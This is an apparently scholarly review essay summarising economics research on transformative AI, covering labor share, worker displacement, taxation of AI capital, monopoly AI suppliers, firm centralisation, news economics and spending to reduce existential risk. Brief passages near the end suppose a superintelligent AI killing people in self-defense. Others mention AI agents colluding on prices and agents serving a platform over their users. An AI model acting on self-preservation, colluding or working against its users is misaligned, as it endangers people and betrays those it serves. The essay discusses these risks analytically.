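Scarce minerals could limit wages as well as growth. Pay holds up in Restrepo's model because an extra unit of compute is always worth A. If compute depends on a fixed supply of minerals, each extra unit is worth less than the last, and pay falls with it. Labor income itself could then approach zero. Restrepo concedes that his argument about the AI-free zone fails if something besides compute and skill is scarce. He replies that AI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and that the total of wages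 and returns to such resources would still rise. But that total could rise while workers who own no land earn less.

The discussants' other major objection is that Restrepo assumes compute will keep growing. Microprocessor performance improved by 52 percent a year from 1994 to 2003 but by only 4 percent a year from 2015 to 2018. Graphics chips, which run most AI, have kept improving for longer but face the same physical limits. Between 2014 and 2023, better algorithms helped language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in computing would have, while more efficient hardware provided a 45-fold increase. If both kinds of improvement ran out, more compute would cost proportionally more money, and firms might stop adding it while people were still cheaper. Thompson and colleagues think compute could then stay limited permanently, in which case the labor share would not necessarily vanish.

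They cite ARC-AGI-2, a test of working out unfamiliar rules, as an example of a task that uses a lot of compute. The best AI scored 16 percent on it in August 2025, against 62 percent for the average person. That score is too old to be good evidence about current AI, but their argument about cost does not depend on it. They also cite an analysis of computer-vision tasks, which found that employing people would still make economic sense for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year.

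They are less concerned about the definition of AGI. Athletes are hard to replace because spectators care about human struggle, so some work may never have a machine equivalent. But for growth to continue without limit, AI only has to do enough tasks to keep output rising, and sport is probably not one it needs to do.

### Which workers could find another job?

Restrepo's workers move to their next-best task at no cost. Real ones have rent to pay while they look. Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, built an index of how well the workers in 356 occupations, covering 95.9 percent of the American workforce, could cope with losing their jobs. It has four ingredients:

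- savings that workers can get at quickly, leaving out homes, businesses and cars and subtracting unsecured debt
- how similar their skills are to those that other jobs need, with more weight on large and growing occupations
- how densely packed with jobs the places where they work are
- the share of workers aged 55 or over, which lowers the score

The authors put the four on a common scale, average them with equal weights and rank the occupations. They then compare the ranking with each occupation's exposure to AI, meaning how much of its work language models could help with.

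Exposure and capacity to adapt tend to go together, with a correlation of 0.5. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-average capacity. Marketing managers are near the top of the ranking. Another 6.1 million workers, 4.2 percent of the total, have high exposure and are in the bottom quarter for capacity. (The editors' introduction gives 7.2 million, which probably comes from an earlier draft.) Most of the 6.1 million do clerical and administrative work, including 2.5 million general office clerks, whose capacity score is 22 out of 100. The share of employment in such jobs is highest in college towns and state capitals like Laramie, Wyoming, and Springfield, Illinois.

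In *Discussion of "AI Exposure and the Adaptive Capacity of Workers"* (2025), Dimitris Papanikolaou mainly argues that exposure to AI is not the same as losing a job. Automatic switching eliminated telephone operators' jobs because it took over all their tasks, whereas software that files an economist's expense reports leaves more time for economics. He would also like to see a version of the adaptive capacity index that counts housing wealth and weights each component by how much it helps people who lose their jobs.

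He adds that workers can lose out even when their occupation does well. In a study of American earnings from 1980 to 2010, he and his coauthors found that technologies that raised demand for an occupation modestly lowered the earnings of those already in it, while newcomers gained. Older workers and those who earned more than their peers in the same occupation lost the most. A reassuring average for financial analysts can therefore hide the analysts who are most at risk.

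So far, the evidence on generative AI points to weaker employment among newcomers instead. In 2025, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in payroll records that employment had fallen more for young workers in occupations more exposed to AI, according to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning*. In a second paper, published in August 2026, the same economists reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19 percent below that of their peers.

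The index is also a better guide to the next few years than to a world with transformative AI. Its exposure scores come from a study of what GPT-4-class models could do, and transferable skills help workers only if there are other jobs to move into. Manning and Aguirre acknowledge that the historical patterns behind the index may not hold if AI makes whole skills redundant across many occupations.

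### What could governments tax?

A falling labor share also leaves governments with less to tax. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood calculate that a tax on wages can raise at most a fraction s/(1 + εs) of output, where s is the labor share and ε measures how strongly people cut their hours when the tax rises. American governments now collect about 25 percent of GDP in taxes of all kinds. If ε is 0.5, a tax on wages could not raise that much once the labor share fell below about 29 percent, and at that threshold the tax rate would have to be 88 percent.

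The chapter divides the future into two stages. In the first, people earn little from work but still do most of the consuming, so governments tax consumption. Someone who earns $100 and pays a 20 percent income tax can buy $80 of goods. A 25 percent sales tax has the same effect, since $80 of goods then costs $100. But the sales tax also falls on people who live off wealth they already have. Unlike a tax on the returns to capital, it does not discourage saving, because it applies equally to spending now and later. The rate would have to be about 37.5 percent to replace all existing American taxes.

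By the same logic, a tax on chatbot or robot services that households buy suits this stage because it is a consumption tax. A tax on compute or robots that firms use in production discourages investment, so Korinek and Lockwood would use it only if evasion and other practical problems limit consumption taxes.

In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) argue that only policies aimed at the ownership of capital and the income from it will lastingly reduce inequality, such as giving everyone a stake or financing a basic income from capital taxes. Capital is already far more concentrated than income. On the Gini scale, where 0 is perfect equality and 1 means that one person has everything, American incomes before redistribution are at 0.42, wealth is at 0.75 and holdings of public stock are above 0.9. The two papers' proposals are more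 similar than they seem, because a consumption tax in an economy without wages is in effect a tax on existing wealth, though it collects that wealth only when the owners spend it.

Korinek and Lockwood's second stage begins when they mostly don't. AI systems, or a few owners who already have all they want, reinvest nearly everything, and human consumption becomes too small to tax. The authors compare the AI's capital to a growing tree and ask how much people should harvest each year. In their simplest version, the best tax rate is

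τ = 1 − β

where β is how much people value consumption next year relative to consumption now. A common estimate for β is 0.96, which makes the tax 4 percent. The tax falls on the capital as well as on its earnings, so it resembles a wealth tax. If an AI system's capital grows from 100 to 120 in a year, after whatever the system spends on its own purposes, the tax takes 4.8, or about a quarter of the gain.

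The formula assumes a logarithmic relation between consumption and well-being. In that special case, the rate depends on human patience and not on how productive AI is, which Agrawal and colleagues call a profound insight. Korinek and Lockwood note that under another standard assumption, which they consider closer to the evidence, the rate rises with AI's productivity and is about 11 percent for the same 20 percent growth. That would take nearly two-thirds of the gain.

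Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, thinks the move to consumption taxes would be fairly easy. Most rich countries already have them, and tax breaks for saving make the American income tax work much like a consumption tax. He worries more about the people out of work and about whether the public would still see the system as legitimate. Most countries tax dividends and profits against economists' advice, and he suspects they do so for the sake of legitimacy. He expects the case for such taxes to be even stronger once AI has made its owners immensely rich.

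He also doubts that a universal basic income, the only kind of transfer in Korinek and Lockwood's model, would be enough. He would consider subsidizing work, including unpaid tasks that mean a lot to the people who do them. Korinek and Lockwood reply in a footnote that subsidizing work makes sense only if work has benefits that people overlook when they decide whether to work, such as political stability or daily structure. Otherwise, people are better off receiving the money and choosing for themselves whether to work.

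Weinzierl asks why AI that humans do not control would let anyone tax it. The chapter doesn't answer this question, but its formula also applies to an AI system that a government or nonprofit runs for people's benefit. Such a system would pay out 4 percent of its resources a year and reinvest the rest.

### Purpose and choice without work

Restrepo's title refers to a loss that transfer payments would not make up for. He writes that if half of all workers stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but after AGI nobody would miss them. Betsey Stevenson's chapter is more hopeful. According to Agrawal and colleagues, she compares the change to the time when appliances took over much of the housework and women found purpose beyond running a household. The comparison is weakened by the fact that many of those women found that purpose in paid jobs. Marinescu, in *Comments on Betsey Stevenson's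 article*, separates income, happiness, and meaning and purpose, and argues that AI could help or harm each of them. A generous basic income would directly secure only income.

People with more free time and money would also have more to decide. *Algorithms As a Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI could help them choose well. Governments now either leave people to their mistakes or nudge everyone toward the same option, such as a default pension plan. An AI adviser could instead help each person work out what they would choose after careful thought with all the available information (their "reflective equilibrium"). This advice would be hard to check because nobody can observe what a person would have chosen after perfect reflection. Users might not be able to tell such an adviser from one that steers them toward a particular company's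 product.

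## Who would hold power, and how much should be spent on safety?

An AI supplier can gain power just by setting its prices, without steering its users. A country with no AI industry of its own may end up poorer as a result.

### Countries that import their AI

Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, model a small country that buys AI from a foreign monopolist. One sector adopts the AI and stops employing unskilled workers, who all move to the other sector, where the added labor lowers their wages. Both sectors sell only at home, so neither can grow by exporting.

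The monopolist can raise its price until firms would do just as well by rehiring workers. Suppose a product takes $4 of skilled labor and $6 of unskilled labor, and AI replaces the unskilled part. If the displaced workers' wages fall by a third, a firm that rehired them would spend $4 + $4 = $8. The monopolist can therefore charge $4 per product, so the cost falls only from $10 to $8. If competing suppliers sold the AI for $1, the cost would fall to $5. Under the monopolist, unskilled workers lose a third of their pay, while some of the things they buy become a fifth cheaper, and much of what firms used to pay them goes to the monopolist abroad.

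Whether the country as a whole gains depends on three things, which the authors multiply together to get the change in its real income:

(m₀/m₁)^α × (F/(F + φ))^(α/(σ−1)) × (Y₁/Y₀)^(1 + α/(σ−1))

The first term is the gain from cheaper production, where the cost of a product falls from m₀ to m₁ and α is the share of spending that goes to the sector using AI. The second is the loss of variety when some firms cannot afford to enter the market. Each firm pays a fixed fee F at home and a fixed fee φ to the monopolist for access to the AI, and σ measures how readily customers switch between firms' products. The third is the change in national income from Y₀ to Y₁, measured relative to the other sector's prices. If α is ½, σ is 3 and there is no access fee, the fall in production cost from $10 to $8 is worth about 12 percent. The country still loses overall if its income falls by more than 8.5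 percent.

Firms adopt the AI anyway because each one looks only at its own costs. None of them takes into account that adoption lowers wages or sends money out of the country.

In the paper, "double harm" means that workers lose when AI arrives at a low price and lose again when its price rises. A small price increase brings back no jobs and only makes goods more expensive, because each firm in the model adopts AI either completely or not at all. In ordinary trade models, a higher price would help these workers because firms would rehire some of them. The second harm is not inevitable. A higher price can even raise unskilled wages if the sector that takes in the displaced workers needs skilled and unskilled people in nearly fixed proportions.

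A regulator who capped only one of the monopolist's two fees would achieve little, since the monopolist would raise the other.

The result depends mainly on the assumption that the profits leave the country. If they stayed and circulated widely, they would raise national income. Even with a foreign supplier, cheap AI usually makes the country as a whole better off, though not its unskilled workers. The model also has no exports, so it is unclear how the country earns the money to pay for its AI. Rival suppliers and open models could keep fees down, but Athey and Scott Morton warn that reducing profits too much might discourage investment in better AI.

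### Hayek and the café manager

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, expect power to become more centralized within firms too. They start from a 1945 essay by the economist Friedrich Hayek, written against colleagues who thought a planning board could run an economy. Hayek argued that only people on the spot have much of the knowledge such a board would need, like which trucks are about to make a journey half empty. He concluded that those people should make the decisions, because nobody could collect all their knowledge in time to use it.

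The paper models this as a café chain with a headquarters and two local managers. No contract can cover everything that might happen, so the parties bargain over the proceeds afterward. A manager who owns the ovens can walk away and run the café alone, which strengthens the manager's bargaining position and gives the manager more reason to learn what the neighborhood likes to eat. If headquarters owned the ovens, it would gain nothing from them without the manager's knowledge, and the manager would put in less effort. Local ownership is therefore better as long as the knowledge stays in the manager's head.

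AI could use sales records, transcripts and recordings of experts at work to turn a manager's know-how into something headquarters can own and copy. Headquarters could then own both the ovens and the knowledge, and coordinate the cafés. In the model, central ownership is certain to be better if coordination multiplies the return on a manager's effort by more than 1 + 3a, where a is the share of that return the manager could earn alone. If a is 0.2, this means raising the return by more than 60 percent.

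Headquarters also has to be able to use all this information. With N cafés, of which it can keep track of K, the threshold becomes

(N/K) × (1 + a(N + 1)/(N − 1))

For central control to be worthwhile with 100 cafés and the same a, coordination has to multiply the return by 2.4 if headquarters can follow only 50 cafés, but by 1.2 if it can follow all 100. AI that reads every café's data would therefore make central control worthwhile in many more firms.

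The cookie chain Mrs. Fields did something like this in the 1980s, when a computer system at headquarters told each store when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also report that retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of American retail spending in 1982 and about a quarter in 2017. This fits their argument, but large chains grew for other reasons too, such as buying in bulk, and a firm's size is weak evidence of who makes the decisions inside it.

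The authors list several reasons decisions could stay local. AI may handle rare situations badly, laws may require a human decision, and some decisions cannot wait for a distant computer. A rover on Mars, for example, has to act on its own because a radio signal from Earth takes several minutes to arrive. They expect such cases to make up a shrinking share of the economy. They worry that the owners of centralized firms would also gain political influence by lobbying and by controlling the AI systems that people use to get information. Workers would have less reason to acquire knowledge that no longer gives them bargaining power.

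Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that headquarters has hard-to-copy knowledge too. A franchise's head office knows about marketing and supply chains, while the franchise manual already covers many local decisions. AI could give a restaurant owner the head office's skills and make the franchise unnecessary. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that AI can pass knowledge from headquarters to local owners, but think central control still works better where outlets depend heavily on one another.

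Goldfarb answers that firms can coordinate without a common owner. Shopify and Amazon provide payments, logistics and data analysis to millions of independent sellers, who decide for themselves what to sell. But the platforms set the fees, so income and power can become more concentrated even as decision-making spreads out, much as when Athey and Scott Morton's monopolist charges firms for access. Goldfarb's argument depends on competition among AI suppliers, and he concedes that wide access to AI would also give more people dangerous tools.

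He also has "quibbles" with the leap from this model to conclusions about planned economies. Agrawal and colleagues make the same leap when they write that the chapter demonstrates central decision-making can be more efficient than markets. The model compares ways of dividing ownership between a headquarters and its managers. It has no competing firms or market prices, which were central to the debate Hayek took part in.

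### Agents, transaction costs and the firm

Three other chapters are about how AI could shift the boundaries between firms and markets. According to Agrawal and colleagues, Hadfield and Koh imagine AI agents that buy, sell and negotiate on their own. They could collude on prices on a scale that people never could, and could get around rules written with human psychology in mind, so contract law and market oversight may need redesigning. Shahidi and coauthors start from the economist Ronald Coase's explanation that firms exist because finding, negotiating with and monitoring outside suppliers costs money. If agents cut those costs to almost nothing, a company would have less reason to do things in-house. The effects would depend heavily on whether people control their own agents or use a platform's, which might serve the platform instead of the user.

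Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs argue that once any start-up can rent genius-level AI, large companies' remaining advantages would be data, relationships and physical assets, so some industries may become more concentrated while others break up. A design agency may need little besides talent, so AI could let one person run it. A delivery company needs warehouses, so AI might help the one with the most warehouses to grow. This difference between industries partly reconciles Goldfarb's view with that of Brynjolfsson and Hitzig.

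### Who would pay for the news?

AI can also weaken the businesses that supply its information. *The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem* (Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet, 2025) extends a paradox that Joseph Stiglitz and Sanford Grossman set out in 1980. As Fortune (2026) explains it, if market prices already reflect all the available information, nobody has a reason to pay to collect it.

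Newspapers have long covered the cost of reporting by selling advertisers their readers' attention. If a chatbot summarizes a newspaper's investigation, the reader gets the news but the newspaper loses the visit and the advertising money. In the simplest version of the model, where nobody publishes lies, the amount of new reporting is

I = ((1 − λ)V/c)^(1/(ε − σ))

Here λ is the share of reading time that AI and other platforms capture, V is how much readers value news, and c is the cost of reporting. The exponent depends on how quickly costs rise as outlets report more (ε) and how much extra time people spend reading when there is more news (σ). If ε is 2 and σ is ½, AI that captures half of the reading time cuts reporting by 37 percent. But if AI also halves the cost of reporting, the amount of reporting doesn't change. If it captures 80 percent, costs have to fall by 80 percent to keep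 reporting at the same level.

The authors then add lies, which are cheaper to produce than the truth. Some readers can spot lies and ignore them, while the rest cannot. If both groups value news equally, the condition for outlets to publish only the truth simplifies to

ω + θ > 1

where ω is the share of readers who can spot a lie and θ is the cost of a lie relative to the truth. Suppose 60 percent of readers can spot lies and a lie costs half as much as the truth. The sum is 1.1 and nobody publishes lies. If AI reduces the relative cost of lying to 0.3, the sum is 0.9 and lies appear, even though readers are no more gullible than before. Better tools for detecting lies would raise ω and work in the other direction.

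In *Discussion of "The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem"*, Li (2025) points out that AI's mistakes now give newspapers some protection, because they give readers a reason to check the source. More accurate AI would remove that reason, and reporting could then collapse instead of declining gradually. Her main criticism is that the paper has no calibration, so readers cannot tell how large these effects would be. She also asks how far the argument applies to science, where patents and grants pay for much of the work.

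Outlets in the model earn money only from visits, not from subscriptions or payments from AI companies, although the European Union and Canada already require some platforms to pay publishers. The model also assumes that AI does no reporting of its own. Transformative AI could presumably read court filings and phone witnesses, which would make reporting much cheaper. But whoever ran such a service would still have to pay for it, and other AI systems could copy its stories.

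### What avoiding a 1 percent risk is worth

Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, asks how much people should pay to lower the chance that AI kills everyone. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they decide, for example, whether a safety rule is worth its cost. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over twenty years, that is $5,000 a year, or between 5 and 6 percent of GDP, which Jones rounds to 5 percent.

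He thinks 1 percent is a cautious figure for the risk, since the median answers in a survey of AI researchers were 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. He also compares the risk with Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to a death rate of about 0.3 percent, though he does not claim this was the right amount.

The $5,000 would be a sensible price for removing the whole risk, but spending may remove only part of it. Jones's model therefore includes how well the money works:

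s/(1 − s) = η × δ × v

Here s is the share of GDP that goes to safety, and δ is the risk. The value of a person's remaining life, v, is about 180 times what they consume in a year. The factor η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. If the risk is 1 percent and η is 0.01, which Jones considers low, the right side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 percent.

In his full baseline, the danger comes once, after ten years, and safety work can remove at most half of the 1 percent risk. Spending an entire year's GDP would lower the risk only to 0.75 percent. Even so, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67 percent. For the United States, that is about $4.7 trillion a year.

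| Assumption | Best spending per year (% of GDP) | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 | 0.67% |
| Initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39% |
| Initial risk is 2% | 23.2 | 1.20% |
| At most 20% of the risk is avoidable | 5.9 | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the avoidable risk | 7.2 | 0.93% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2 | 0.62% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5 | 0.56% |

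Each row changes one assumption. When Jones varied them all at once in 10 million simulations, optimal spending on safety averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in about 65 percent of the runs, but zero in a third of them. Agrawal and colleagues report the baseline of around 16 percent in their introduction but don't mention the runs where optimal spending was zero.

The cases where the best amount is zero show how much the result depends on the effectiveness of safety spending. Removing the avoidable half of the risk is worth about 0.6 of a year's GDP. To a close approximation, spending is worthwhile only if this value, multiplied by the share of the avoidable risk that spending a year's GDP would remove and by the number of years, exceeds 1. In the baseline, the product is 0.6 × 0.5 × 10 = 3. If safety spending were only a fifth as effective, the product would be 0.6, and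 the best amount would fall from trillions of dollars a year to zero. Jones has no data on effectiveness and treats every value in a wide range as equally likely.

Except in the last row of the table, Jones counts only people who are alive now and would pay to avoid their own deaths, so a reader who gives no weight to the unborn can still accept his conclusion. Philosophers such as Toby Ord and William MacAskill, by contrast, stress the trillions of people who might never be born. Giving weight to one future generation as large as the present one nearly doubles the baseline.

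The model assumes that people will build advanced AI. In an earlier paper, which he summarized in his workshop slides, Jones asked whether they should build it if it would raise growth to 10 percent a year but might kill everyone. Under one standard assumption about the value of extra consumption, people should accept a risk as high as 33 percent. If extra consumption loses its value faster as people get richer, the limit falls to 2 percent or less. Even then, risks of around 25 percent could be worth taking if AI also halved death rates from other causes.

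### What would the money buy, and who would pay?

Jones says in his slides that spending $100 billion a year, a third of 1 percent of American GDP, is easy to justify. He leaves open whether the money should go to safety research, slowing AI down or steering it toward narrow uses such as medicine. In *I think we will be ok*, written after he attended the workshop, Gans claims that the only known safety measure is to slow AI down sharply, and that this will not happen because AI is too valuable. He takes some comfort from this, reasoning that people will not threaten a superintelligent AI they value that much, so it will have no need to kill them in self-defense. But this argument does not cover people who use AI to design a virus, which is one of Jones's two main scenarios and the kind of danger Gans himself thinks deserves more attention.

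Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, agrees that society should invest heavily in reducing the risk but doubts that governments will. She compares it with the risk of an asteroid strike. By her rough estimate, the United States has spent $3 billion to lower the chance of an asteroid wiping out its population by 0.0012 percentage points over ten years. With 340 million people, that saves about 4,000 lives on average, at about $750,000 each, a tenth of Jones's comparable figure of $7.5 million. Chevalier's estimate relies on a guess that the spending permanently halved the danger, and it measures what governments actually spend rather than how much they should.

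Spending is low even though only 9 percent of American adults in a 2023 survey thought NASA should stay out of asteroid defense. Chevalier suggests that voters may find it hard to judge very small risks, or may consider extinction less bad than the sum of all the individual deaths. Countries can also leave the cost to others, because deflecting an asteroid protects everyone. Hardly any countries outside the United States and Europe spend a meaningful amount.

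She expects AI to be harder than an asteroid threat, because a country could profit by continuing to develop AI while others hold back, but nobody profits from leaving an asteroid alone. If the United States slowed its own development, other countries might take more risks to catch up, which would undo some of the safety gained.
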